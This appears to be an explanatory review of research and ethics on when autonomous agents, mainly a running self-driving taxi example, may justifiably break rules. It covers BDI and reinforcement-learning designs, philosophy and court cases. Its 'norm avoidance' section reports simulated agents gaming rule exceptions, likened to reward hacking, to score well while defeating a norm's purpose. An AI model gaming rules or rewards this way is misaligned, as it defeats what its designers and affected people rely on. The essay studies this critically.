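López y López and colleagues object that decision rules based on gain and loss, or on the chance of being caught, are too specific to model the different ways autonomous agents treat norms. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh make the more basic objection that sanctions can't determine whether breaking a norm is legitimate, because the legitimacy of the decision should determine the sanction. They mention an "assertive" driving mode announced by Tesla, in which a car may roll through a stop although traffic laws generally require it to halt. If the police rarely fine drivers for this, a decision rule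 based on expected sanctions would allow it, however dangerous the junction.

Sanctions can still be useful evidence. An agent can infer from a higher fine for speeding near a school that lawmakers think the offence is serious. But an agent that relies on the fine alone will go wrong when the fine doesn't reflect the harm, such as when a broken camera lets a driver avoid the fine but speeding is still dangerous. Singh and Singh draw their own criteria for legitimate deviation from philosophy and case law.

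### Norms as something to reason about

Earlier social simulations had hard-coded norms into their agents' behaviour. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur proposed deliberative normative agents as an alternative. Alcaraz explains that such an agent is aware of norms and can recognise, adopt and, in specific contexts, deliberately violate them. A taxi of this kind would store "cars stay off the pavement" in its knowledge of the city. If its planner produced a route over the kerb, the taxi could detect that the route broke a norm and then consider whether to take it anyway.

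Later designs, including two that Alcaraz surveys, differ in what they let the agent consider. Kollingbaum and Norman's agents label forbidden actions instead of deleting them, but they ignore punishment and break a norm only when they can't comply with all their norms at once. A taxi built this way would make way for the fire engine only if another norm required it to. Cardoso and Oliveira's agents calculate expected gains, but they also vary in "social awareness", and an agent with enough of it will meet an obligation even against its own interest.

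### BOID

Many agent programs use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. Beliefs describe the world, desires are outcomes the agent would like, and intentions are outcomes it has committed to. *The BOID architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations as a fourth component. These components can produce conflicting outputs, and *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve these conflicts.

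In an invented example, a taxi is stuck in a queue on its way to the station. It follows a simplified procedure. It goes through its components, which include obligations and desires, in a fixed order and accepts each output that doesn't contradict something it has already accepted. A social taxi puts obligations before desires, and a selfish taxi does the opposite.

| Step | Social taxi | Selfish taxi |
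|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: there is a queue ahead and the pavement is clear. Accepted. | Belief: the same. Accepted. |
| 2 | Obligation: stay off the pavement. Accepted. | Desire: pass the queue on the pavement. Accepted. |
| 3 | Intention: take the passenger to the station. Accepted. | Intention: the same. Accepted. |
| 4 | Desire: pass the queue on the pavement. Rejected, because it contradicts step 2. | Obligation: stay off the pavement. Rejected, because it contradicts step 2. |
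| Result | Waits in the queue | Drives along the pavement |

Both taxis put beliefs first, which makes them realistic. A taxi that put desires before beliefs might plan its trip as if the queue weren't there.

The output is a set of goals that the agent can pursue with standard planning methods, as Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) explain in *BOID*. BOID also has feedback loops, so that the agent considers all the effects of an action before committing to it. For example, the selfish taxi could feed its plan back in, conclude that it would be driving among pedestrians, and find that this triggered further obligations. But because it ranks obligations last, it would also reject these if they conflicted with its plan.

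Neither order handles the fire engine well. Suppose the designer gives both taxis a desire to let emergency vehicles past. The social taxi rejects this desire because it conflicts with the obligation to stay off the pavement. The selfish taxi acts on it, but also on its desire for shortcuts. If the designer makes letting emergency vehicles past an obligation instead, the social taxi has two conflicting obligations, and the order of the four components doesn't determine which one it follows. The designer then has to rank the obligations or use a method such as value-based argumentation.

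### Normative BDI agents

Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, criticise BOID for handling only obligations and for having a programmer fix them in advance. A BOID taxi could not add the station's local rule about where to wait after discovering it. Their own design, called n-BDI, attaches a degree between 0 and 1 to each belief, desire and norm, and handles norms in four steps:

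1. An acquisition component keeps a list of the norms that seem to be in force. It uses only the agent's knowledge of the world and ignores its goals.
2. When a norm's condition comes true, the agent creates an instance of the norm that applies to its current situation.
3. A compliance component decides which instances to obey.
4. The agent turns those instances into desires, which influence its choice of plan.

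The third step uses a theory of coherence from the philosopher Paul Thagard. The agent builds a graph whose nodes are pieces of information. Each link has a weight, positive if the two pieces support each other and negative if they conflict. The agent then divides the nodes into accepted and rejected to satisfy as much of the total weight as possible. It satisfies a positive link by accepting both nodes or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other.

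An example with invented weights shows how this differs from a fixed order. A taxi's norm against driving on the pavement conflicts with its goal of mounting the kerb, and the conflict has a strength of 0.9. Pedestrians on the pavement support the norm, while either a hurried passenger or a waiting fire engine supports the goal. The taxi can see all of these, so it always accepts them as facts.

| Situation | Accept the norm only | Accept the goal only | Accept both |
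|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried passenger (0.2), a few pedestrians (0.5) | 0.5 + 0.9 = **1.4** | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Fire engine (0.8), a few pedestrians (0.5) | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.9 = **1.7** | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Fire engine (0.8), crowded pavement (0.9) | 0.9 + 0.9 = **1.8** | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |

This taxi refuses the shortcut, makes way for the fire engine when the pavement is nearly empty, and stays in the road when the pavement is crowded, while neither BOID taxi could do all three.

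But the result depends on the weights. The method that Criado and colleagues build on derives them from how the agent's beliefs, desires and other attitudes follow from one another. Coherence therefore measures how well a norm fits what the agent already believes and wants, so the shortcut would also be coherent for a taxi with a strong enough desire for speed.

The design also requires that an agent's desire for an outcome and its aversion to the same outcome add up to no more than 1. If the taxi has an aversion of 0.7 to being on the pavement, its desire to be there can be at most 0.3. Criado Pacheco's later thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, bases an agent's willingness to comply on its interests, expectations and emotions.

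### Norms in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. It has no explicit list of desires and obligations to rank. Designers have tried several ways of adding norms to this process, and an example from Alcaraz helps to compare them. A taxi in a city with a 50 km/h limit sees a customer by the road. It is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking space nearby.

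| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The designer can **subtract a penalty from the reward** for each violation. With a penalty of 30, stopping on the road is still worth 70, more than the 60 for driving legally, so the taxi stops. With a penalty of 50, it drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. This is the earlier penalty calculation with a detection rate of 100%. If a richer customer raised the reward for stopping to 200, the penalty would have to exceed 140. Alcaraz points out that if rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is certain to be large enough.

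Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either. An agent facing a loss of 10 could improve its result to 0 by breaking a rule, and a second violation would add no further penalty.

The designer can instead make the norm a **hard constraint**, ruling out any behaviour that leads to a forbidden state. In a method by Makarova and Abbas, which Alcaraz describes, the agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each state. It then computes how to complete its task while avoiding the forbidden states. This amounts to regimentation and has the same weakness. It doesn't cover situations in which norms conflict and no route satisfies them all. The agent also has to remember where each action leads from each state, which is unrealistic on a real road.

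Neufeld and colleagues designed a supervisor that works out which actions are legal in the current situation and lets the learner choose only among those. This can be short-sighted. For example, a taxi might legally enter a lane whose only exit is across the pavement. It would then have no legal action left, and it would be poorly prepared to choose the least harmful illegal one because it had trained only to predict rewards.

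Neufeld also developed an agent that learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. Alcaraz uses a version that first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward. In the example, it discards both stopping and driving at 70 km/h, then chooses 50 km/h. The agent never accepts more expected violations in exchange for a higher reward, but it can still act when every option breaks a norm.

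In Alcaraz's system, a judge compares arguments from the people the taxi's behaviour affects and decides after each action whether the taxi has broken a norm. The taxi company might argue that taxis may stop on the road to pick up customers, and the police might answer that this doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. The taxi needs the judge only during training. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, it learned to deliver its passenger without violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 points.

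An agent that always puts avoiding violations first would not help the fire engine in the running example. Waiting in the road breaks no rule, so the taxi would wait, however large the reward for moving. It would mount the kerb only if the rule had an exception for emergencies.

Alcaraz also tried a more flexible version that accepts any action whose expected number of violations is within a set margin of the minimum. With a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across a square of pavement to earn a higher reward, while the strict version stayed on the road. The margin limits the number of violations regardless of the reasons for them, so it permits shortcuts as well as emergency manoeuvres.

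### Norm avoidance

Agents can also exploit exceptions written into the rules. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, a taxi could exceed the speed limit if it was running late with a passenger on board, and the system counted any evening trip with a passenger as late. The taxi lost no points for time spent before the pick-up, so it learned to wait until evening, collect its passenger and then drive fast. It earned the highest possible score, 140.5, with no violations.

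An agent can formally keep a norm but defeat its purpose, for instance by bringing about the condition that switches the norm off. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. In the running example, a taxi whose norm against using the pavement has an exception for fire engines could pull in front of one on purpose, then use the pavement to get past a queue. Counting violations won't reveal this behaviour. It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a badly specified reward without doing what its designer wanted, except that an agent avoiding a norm may do exactly the task its designer wanted, but in a way the norm was supposed to prevent.

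People do this too. Alcaraz cites reports that dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because owners were allowed out for walks. A law against adopting dogs for this reason would also affect people who simply wanted a dog. Alcaraz argues we can demand more of machines because they have no such rights.

The remedy keeps track of whether the agent itself switched the norm off. It holds the agent responsible if another available action would have made this less likely. Alcaraz tested three versions, each of which applies a list of priorities in order:

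- **Lex** minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent is responsible for, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two priorities before reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to do so with the least use of any exception, whoever caused it.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but excuses an exception that the agent caused while pursuing another goal, as long as it could expect to reach that goal without misusing the exception.

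The tests used six small cases in which every action had a certain outcome. A fourth agent, for comparison, considered only reward.

| Case | Behaviour that Alcaraz counts as correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, and there is no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
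| A household may buy extra power only if it has taken less than its best amount from a shared pool | Take the best amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The household takes less because it shares power with neighbours | Share, then buy extra power | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed if it is late, and waiting would bring in more passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
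| A tram waits to serve a busy stop | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total correct** | | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

The two power cases show what Lex-O adds. In both, the household takes less from the pool and could then buy extra power. It should not buy the extra power if it cut its use just to qualify, but it may if it was helping its neighbours. Alcaraz acknowledges that others may judge the neighbours case differently, and by their judgment Lex-C would get all six cases right.

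These results show that the remedy can work in simple cases, but Alcaraz wrote both the definition of norm avoidance and the cases that test it. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a designer to label the agent's goals, which is harder in a real city than in a diagram with a few states. None of the versions covers two cooperating agents that each switch off a norm for the other.

The test of responsibility is also very broad. Suppose a tram falls behind schedule because it stopped for a child on the track. Driving on would have kept it on time, so the tram counts as responsible for being late under the definition. Lex would then count any use of the late-running exception against the tram. Lex-O could excuse the delay only if the designer had listed the child's safety among the tram's goals.

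## When is breaking a rule ethically required?

A designer who wants a self-driving taxi to mount the kerb to let a fire engine pass, but not to take a shortcut, has to specify which reasons justify breaking the rule. The designer also has to decide whether such a reason only permits the taxi to break the rule or requires it to.

### Excused, permitted and required violations

Suppose three taxis put two wheels on an empty pavement in a city whose traffic code makes no exceptions.

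- One hears a siren from a film set and makes way for a fire engine that isn't there. It should have stayed in the road but couldn't have known that, so we can excuse the violation.
- Another swerves to avoid a falling branch that would have dented its roof. It was free to do this, but nobody could have complained if it had braked and taken the dent.
- Another makes way for a real fire engine. If staying in the road would have been wrong, the violation was required.

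*Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes justifications from excuses. A justification is a reason not to penalise an agent that broke a norm on purpose. An excuse is an argument that keeping the norm was out of the agent's control. The paper cites four kinds of excuse from the philosopher Bernard Gert: limits on what the agent could know, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure. An excuse doesn't make the act right, so after the film-set incident the taxi's operator should improve its siren detector. The taxi that met a real fire engine needs no correction.

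### Six conditions for a justified violation

Six conditions recur in the literature, though different writers stress different ones.

Breaking a rule is ethically required only if keeping it would cause serious harm. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He thinks helping others takes priority over a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A small benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because the promise gives the friend a claim on him.

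The harm also has to be foreseeable and closely linked to keeping the rule before anyone can be obliged to break it. Singh and Singh infer this condition from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. Two railway employees helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped his package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over a scale that injured Mrs Palsgraf. New York's Court of Appeals rejected her claim because the employees could not have foreseen the harm. The case concerned negligence, and the employees weren't deciding whether to break a rule, so it supports the condition only by analogy.

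Breaking a rule is ethically required only if the agent has no acceptable way to comply. Slavkovik and colleagues require an agent that claims a justification to show that obeying the norm wasn't feasible. Gert likewise argues that a violation may be justified when it is necessary to uphold another norm. For example, a taxi that can let a fire engine past by turning into a side street doesn't need to drive on the pavement.

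Proportionality means weighing the harm from breaking the rule against the harm from keeping it. Singh and Singh describe a car that fails this test by crossing to the wrong side of a busy road, risking several head-on collisions to avoid a minor crash. Ross adds that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, since we wouldn't generally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive. On his view, a taxi could not knock down a pedestrian to speed up a rescue, even if doing so would save more people than it harmed.

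The violation should also be limited in scope. Slavkovik and colleagues mention this condition for protest, where dissidents are supposed to break only the norms they morally object to. It makes sense in emergencies too. A car that crosses the kerb to let a fire engine pass should not speed along the pavement or stay there after the engine has gone.

Finally, the agent needs good evidence. Ross asks people to study the situation as fully as they can, but warns that they will still have only a considered opinion and will be taking a moral risk. If he later learned that a different act had been right, he would say that he had acted wrongly but was not to blame. The same judgment applies to the taxi at the film set.

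### From permission to duty

A violation can meet all six conditions and still be optional. Ross's account suggests that breaking a rule becomes a duty when the reason for breaking it is a duty that outweighs the duty to keep it. Avoiding a dent only serves the owner's interest, but people trapped in a fire have a claim to help. The taxi is also blocking their rescue, so the stricter duty not to cause harm applies as well as the duty to help.

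Psychiatrists normally have to keep what patients tell them confidential, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, a court treated breaking that rule as required. A patient named Poddar told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he did. The psychiatrist had warned campus police but not Tarasoff or her parents. Singh and Singh report that California's Supreme Court let her parents bring a claim against him for failing to warn. The psychiatrist knew of a serious danger to a particular person and was in a position to prevent it.

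A human driver might object that a duty can demand too great a sacrifice. Ross would accept this objection in few cases, because he thinks a great part of duty binds us however much we must sacrifice. In the taxi's case, the sacrifice would probably be a scuffed wheel and a fine.

Bertea (2025) argues in *Doing What the Law Requires by Breaking Mandatory Laws* that the duty to break a law can even be a legal duty. He thinks this sounds contradictory only if we equate the law with the commands that officials issue and enforce. But he deliberately gives no conditions for when such a duty arises, so his argument would not help a designer decide a particular case.

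### How much weight a rule has

To weigh harm against a rule, an agent needs some view of how much the rule itself matters. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think it doesn't matter in itself. Ross describes the view of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall that the only duty is to produce good, so an agent should settle any conflict by asking which action would produce the most good. This view has the advantage of applying one question to every case, and it explains why someone should break a trivial promise to carry out a rescue.

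Consequentialists can still value rules, because an agent that works out every decision from scratch will make mistakes, and other people can't plan around it. Rule consequentialists therefore assess rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. They would favor a traffic code that let cars make way for fire engines, because it would almost certainly do more good than one that didn't.

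Ross objects to Moore's theory with an example in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, and the other consequences are equally good. The theory requires breaking the promise, but Ross believes that only a much greater difference could justify that. A consequentialist can reply that broken promises normally damage trust, and that our intuitions may reflect this damage even when Ross tells us to leave it out.

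In Ross's theory, we have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. Each one counts for or against an act, and what we ought to do depends on all of them together. An outweighed duty still has force. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger still feels some compunction and owes the friend something for it. This is close to the idea of a justified violation. The theory's weakness is that it has no formula for ranking duties. Ross replies that Moore's theory has none for ranking different kinds of good, such as knowledge and pleasure.

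Ross gives three grounds for obeying the law: gratitude for the benefits a country has provided, an implicit promise made by living there, and the usefulness of its laws. An autonomous taxi has received no benefits and made no promise, although its operator arguably did both when it took out a licence. Only usefulness clearly applies to the taxi itself, and a law is least useful when obeying it would block a rescue.

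The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejects weighing a legitimate authority's decision as one reason among others. Himma quotes Raz's claim that such a decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends" in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. Lawmakers already weighed pedestrians' safety against drivers' convenience when they made the pavement ban, so a driver who counts the ban as one reason and then weighs safety and convenience again counts them twice.

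Raz's test for authority, quoted in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021), is whether people would better comply with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. He therefore doesn't defend blind obedience. Traffic law often passes the test, because drivers can't each decide which side of the road to use and lawmakers can study thousands of accidents. But a taxi with a fire engine stuck behind it may have information that the lawmakers never considered, and then its own judgement could do better. It is hard to limit such exceptions. In a master's thesis, Coke (2018) worries that Raz's theory may justify selective obedience, depending on the reasons that apply to each person. A very good driver, for instance, might claim every day that they can judge a safe speed better than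 the lawmakers who set the limit.

Gert's test limits such claims by considering whether impartial, reasonable people would publicly allow a violation, meaning that everyone would know this kind of violation was allowed. In Slavkovik and colleagues' summary, a violation is strongly justifiable if all such people would allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. The good driver's violation is unjustifiable if no impartial person would let everyone who felt sure of their skill ignore speed limits. The test doesn't settle disagreements between people who balance risks differently. It also shows only what people would allow, so even a strongly justifiable violation needs a further argument, such as Ross's, to make it a duty.

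In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) argues that we have no duty to follow a law simply because it is the law, because our primary obligation is autonomy, the refusal to be ruled. He defines authority as the right to be obeyed, and obeying a command as doing something because a particular person has ordered it. Singh and Singh cite him for the opposite view, that people must give up their moral autonomy and respect authority.

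Wolff does not recommend ignoring the law. On a sinking ship, he might follow the captain's orders because disobedience would cause confusion, but he would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and everyone else was following them. Similarly, he would obey traffic law because pedestrians rely on it. On this view, the pavement ban would matter only for the good it did. His argument is about beings with free will and reason, so it applies more directly to the taxi's designer than to the taxi.

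### Singh and Singh's reasons and court cases

Singh and Singh looked for criteria in court cases because most research on norm violation relies on examples that the researchers made up. People usually settle clear disputes out of court, so cases tend to concern the borderline, and lawyers may argue over them for days. Singh and Singh group the reasons for breaking a norm into four categories, each with an example of a driverless car:

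- To protect the interests of the people it serves, it crosses a solid line to avoid a crash that might injure its passenger.
- To promote those people's values, it drives at night without headlights so that nosy neighbours can't see when its passenger comes and goes.
- To serve the public interest, it blocks a car that is about to merge into the path of an ambulance, although it has no authority to block anyone.
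- To protest against a norm, it blocks a foreign dignitary's route, partly in opposition to laws that favour senior politicians.

Having one of these reasons isn't enough, as the unlit car suggests. Singh and Singh assess each violation by three "validity claims" adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If the justification for a car driving on the wrong side of the road is that it was avoiding a collision, the objective claim is that a collision was about to happen, and the subjective claim is that the car believed this. The practical claim is that the manoeuvre was sensible in the circumstances, such as heavy traffic. A defensible act should satisfy all three, though courts usually concentrate on one.

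In the table, Singh and Singh's category of interests is split between people acting for themselves and professionals acting for a client.

| Reason | Case | What happened | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own interest | *Ploof v. Putnam* | A man tied his boat to a stranger's dock in a storm, and the court held that this wasn't trespass | Objective |
| Own interest | *Re A* | A court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins against their parents' wishes, because otherwise both would die | Practical |
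| Client's interest | *Jaffee v. Redmond* | The court protected a therapist's notes on a police officer who had killed someone | Objective |
| Client's interest | *Tarasoff* | The court limited confidentiality when a patient was about to harm someone | Practical |
| Values | *Masterpiece Cakeshop* | A baker refused on religious grounds to provide a cake for a same-sex wedding | Subjective |
| Values | Conscientious objectors | The law lets them avoid certain kinds of military service | Practical |
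| Public interest | *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* | The court found that barring non-citizens from practising law was discriminatory | Practical |
| Protest | *Clay v. United States* | The court overturned Muhammad Ali's conviction for refusing the draft | Practical |

*Ploof* is the closest to the taxi's situation. Ploof's family was on board, and when the dock owner's employee untied the boat, the storm destroyed it and injured them. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. The court found no trespass, so it treated the case as an exception to the rule rather than a justified violation.

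Other cases give weaker support. Singh and Singh use *Masterpiece Cakeshop* to show that personal values don't justify discrimination. They also draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that duties to one's own community don't justify grave harm to outsiders. But in *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018 because the state's civil rights commission had been hostile to his religion, so the decision didn't settle whether personal values can justify discrimination. The court ruled for Ali because the draft board had given no reason for refusing him an exemption, so it didn't rule that his protest justified breaking the law.

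The public-interest category is the most relevant to the fire engine example, but it has no case of an individual breaking a rule to help the public. *Andrews* challenged a discriminatory rule, and the other examples are government measures, such as smoking bans on aircraft. Singh and Singh also found no cases about people speeding to hospital because they believed there was an emergency, and they suggest that police officers overlook such speeding if nobody gets hurt. Court records therefore miss many of the violations that people accept without argument. The cases come only from American, Canadian and English courts, and Singh and Singh expect personal interest to count for less in collectivist cultures.

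Their framework still shows why the reason for breaking a rule matters. They imagine a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. If the volunteer wants to help the client buy an expensive house, the violation fails the objective test, because the client may be unable to afford the payments. They think the violation could pass all three tests if the volunteer instead wants to offset a bank's bias against minorities. This second judgement is doubtful, because overstating the income could leave that client with unaffordable payments too.

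### Breaking a rule to change it

Civil disobedience aims to change a law or policy, unlike an emergency violation such as the taxi driving onto the pavement to make way for a fire engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the philosopher John Rawls's widely accepted definition of it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to bring about such a change. On this account, protesters accept the legal consequences to show their respect for the rule of law.

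Henry David Thoreau refused for years to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war with Mexico, and went to jail for it in 1846. He defended his refusal as a way to withdraw cooperation from the government. Singh and Singh attribute to him the view that we have a duty to break a law if obeying it would make us agents of injustice towards others. As with the taxi blocking the fire engine, the duty depends on the agent's own part in the harm.

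The six conditions don't apply neatly to protest. The case for Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat rested on the injustice of segregation, not on what would have happened if she had stood up that day. Gert asks instead whether the person has some reason to believe that disobeying will help reduce the evil the law causes.

Limited scope is also disputed. Parks broke the law she opposed, but anti-war protesters who occupy a government building don't object to the law against trespass. A strict rule against breaking any law except the unjust one would condemn them. Most scholars accept such indirect disobedience because some injustices can't be disobeyed directly. For example, where the law doesn't recognise same-sex marriage, a same-sex couple can't defy it by marrying. Bertea's argument covers only direct disobedience, since indirect disobedience also requires a reason for breaking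 a law that isn't itself objectionable.

Rawls expected protesters to act openly and warn the authorities in advance. Critics point out that the police could then stop the protesters. Some would count Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards.

Singh and Singh also take criteria from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, including peaceful means, support for the powerless and a public explanation. Young's position is less definite in *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), a translation of her 2001 article. She writes a dialogue between two invented characters, an activist and a "deliberative democrat" who wants opponents to reason their way to an agreement. The activist replies that powerful people control such discussions. He rejects deliberate violence except in self-defence and rules out serious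 damage to property, but Young doesn't think that lesser damage during a protest always deserves condemnation. She considers both characters' approaches necessary and doesn't recommend one over the other, so the activist's principles shouldn't be read as her test for justified disobedience.

### The fire engine and the late passenger

Suppose one taxi is blocking a fire engine on a narrow street beside an almost empty pavement. Another is in a queue with a passenger who is about to miss a train. The traffic code forbids both taxis, without exception, from driving on the pavement.

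| Condition | Fire engine | Late passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from complying | People may die in the fire | The passenger misses a train |
| Close, foreseeable link | The taxi can tell that it is blocking the engine | The taxi can predict the delay |
| No compliant alternative | The traffic ahead isn't moving and there is no side street | The passenger can walk or take the next train |
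| Proportionality | A small risk to pedestrians against a danger to life | A risk to pedestrians against a short delay |
| Limited scope | Two wheels on the pavement until the engine passes | A drive past the whole queue, with the same reason on many other mornings |
| Good evidence | Siren, flashing lights and the engine itself | The timetable and the traffic |

The late passenger's case meets the conditions on foreseeability and evidence but fails the rest. Being certain of the delay doesn't make it serious enough. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise call speeding unjustifiable when the aim is to arrive sooner, but strongly justifiable when the passenger has a medical emergency.

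The fire engine case meets all six. The taxi is also the obstacle, nobody else can move it, and moving has only minor downsides, so making way is a duty. If the pavement were crowded, driving onto it would be disproportionate, and the taxi would have to wait for people to clear a space.

The case of a surgeon late for an emergency operation would be harder to judge. The harm from her delay might be serious enough to justify breaking a rule, but the taxi may have no evidence beyond her word, and a colleague might be able to operate instead.

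### If every agent judges for itself

A parent can let a child walk ahead on the pavement because drivers aren't supposed to decide each time whether to drive on it. If they did, the child's safety would depend on the judgement of strangers, many of them in a hurry. Other drivers might also copy a violation without knowing the reason for it.

Even good judgement produces many errors when real emergencies are rare. In a hypothetical example, a fleet of taxis gets stuck in 10,000 queues, and in ten of them a fire engine needs a taxi to mount the kerb to let it past. The software recognises 99% of real emergencies and mistakes 1% of the other queues for emergencies. Taxis would mount the kerb correctly about ten times and needlessly about 100 times, so only about one violation in 11 would be justified.

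But an agent can break a rule for good reasons without judging every case from scratch. Suppose the software also requires flashing lights and a radio signal from the engine, and this cuts the error rate from 1% to one in 100,000. The expected number of needless trips then falls from 100 to 0.1. Even if the stricter test missed one real emergency in ten, the other nine engines would still get through. Pedestrians could also keep relying on the ban, because they would hear the siren. Gert's test supports this kind of limit, since people can more safely allow a violation publicly when they can see whether its conditions hold.

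The reply works less well for emergencies that nobody anticipated. No one will have agreed on a signal for them, so the agent has to rely more on its own judgement, which other people have less chance to check. Yet unforeseen cases are also the ones that fixed rules handle worst.

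## How can an agent be built to break a rule for good reason?

Besides the conditions for a justified violation, software needs a procedure for deciding whether to break a rule. Researchers have tried reasoning from the values a rule protects, comparing the situation with cases experts have judged, and asking a language model to score how legitimate a violation would be.

### Reasoning from values

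Bollards that keep vehicles out of a park will also keep out an ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack there. Bench-Capon and Modgil use this example to show that a rule can harm the value it serves, here the safety of people in the park. To detect this problem, an agent must store the value as well as the rule. It can then work out how keeping or breaking the rule would affect that value.

The agent starts by building a diagram of possible states and the transitions between them. Each transition depends on what everyone does at once. For example, a taxi that pulls into the other lane gets a different result if the oncoming car brakes. For every value, the agent then labels each transition + if it promotes the value, − if it demotes it, or = if it leaves it unchanged.

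The labels supply arguments for and against each action, such as "drive along the pavement, because that promotes progress" and "stay off the pavement, because driving there demotes safety". Other arguments can dispute the facts, the predicted effects or the labels. Where two arguments conflict, the agent consults its ordering of values:

an attack succeeds if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks

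Suppose a taxi's passenger is late for a train, and the taxi ranks safety above progress. The safety argument defeats the progress argument, and the progress argument's attack on it fails, so the taxi stays in the queue. A taxi that ranked progress above safety would drive along the pavement. The method gives a single set of winning arguments as long as arguments that appeal to the same value don't attack each other in a circle.

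### The parked car

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to the British rule of driving on the left, which serves progress and safety. A car finds a stationary obstacle in its lane while another car approaches, and both could stop safely. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 combinations of actions. The table summarises the main results for the car behind the obstacle.

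| Its action | With an oncoming car | With no oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Hits the obstacle, demoting its own progress and safety | The same |
| Stop | Demotes its own progress | The same |
| Change lane | Crashes head-on if the other car continues or slows; if the other car stops, only that car's progress suffers | Demotes nothing |
| Mount the pavement | Puts an unknown number of pedestrians at risk | The same |

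Stopping obeys the law but demotes progress, one of the values the law is meant to serve, so the car has a reason to consider breaking the law. When another car is approaching, Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most drivers to stop anyway. Only a driver who cared more about progress than about the risk would pull out and rely on the other car to brake.

If the other lane is empty, changing lanes is better than stopping. It is also better than mounting the pavement, however unlikely it is that anyone is there. Comparing these options therefore shows both that the car should break the rule and how best to break it.

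Bench-Capon and Modgil, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, suggest that an agent can save the main features of such a case as an exception, so that it needn't work out the answer again. Many traffic codes probably contain this exception already, because drivers pass parked cars every day. The example therefore shows how an agent can choose between manoeuvres more clearly than it shows how an agent can decide that a violation is justified. Saving an exception also means that no violation is recorded.

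The method has no measure of how much an action promotes or demotes a value. A bruised ankle and a death both count as a minus for safety, so an ordering of values can't express proportionality. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave measuring degrees to future work. The agent must also recognise an unforeseen event before it can label the transitions that follow. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect the agent to build a new diagram from its own understanding of cause and effect, but in the parked-car example they did this themselves.

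### Where the ordering comes from

Bench-Capon and Modgil draw on earlier work that describes moral behaviour as not putting a lesser value for oneself above a more important value for others. By this standard, a driver shouldn't risk a pedestrian's life to save a minute. The standard doesn't give a complete ordering of values, and they accept that morality may allow several orderings.

Court decisions are one source for learning how to rank values, since judges often have to prefer one value to another. A program called AGATHA builds theories of a set of cases and improves them until it finds the one that best explains the decisions, including the ranking of values behind them. But few everyday violations reach court, and a ranking learned from old cases will need updating as public opinion changes.

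Stories are another source for an ordering of values. In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food and the grasshopper dies. Bench-Capon and Modgil read the ant as putting justice above the grasshopper's life. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father puts mercy above justice by taking back a son who has wasted his inheritance. A designer who relied on stories would have to choose which to follow, and that choice would settle the ordering.

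They don't propose learning the ordering from large datasets. A rule learned that way gets its authority from the number of cases that support it, so the method is poor at finding exceptions. In law, a single decision by a senior court can create an exception.

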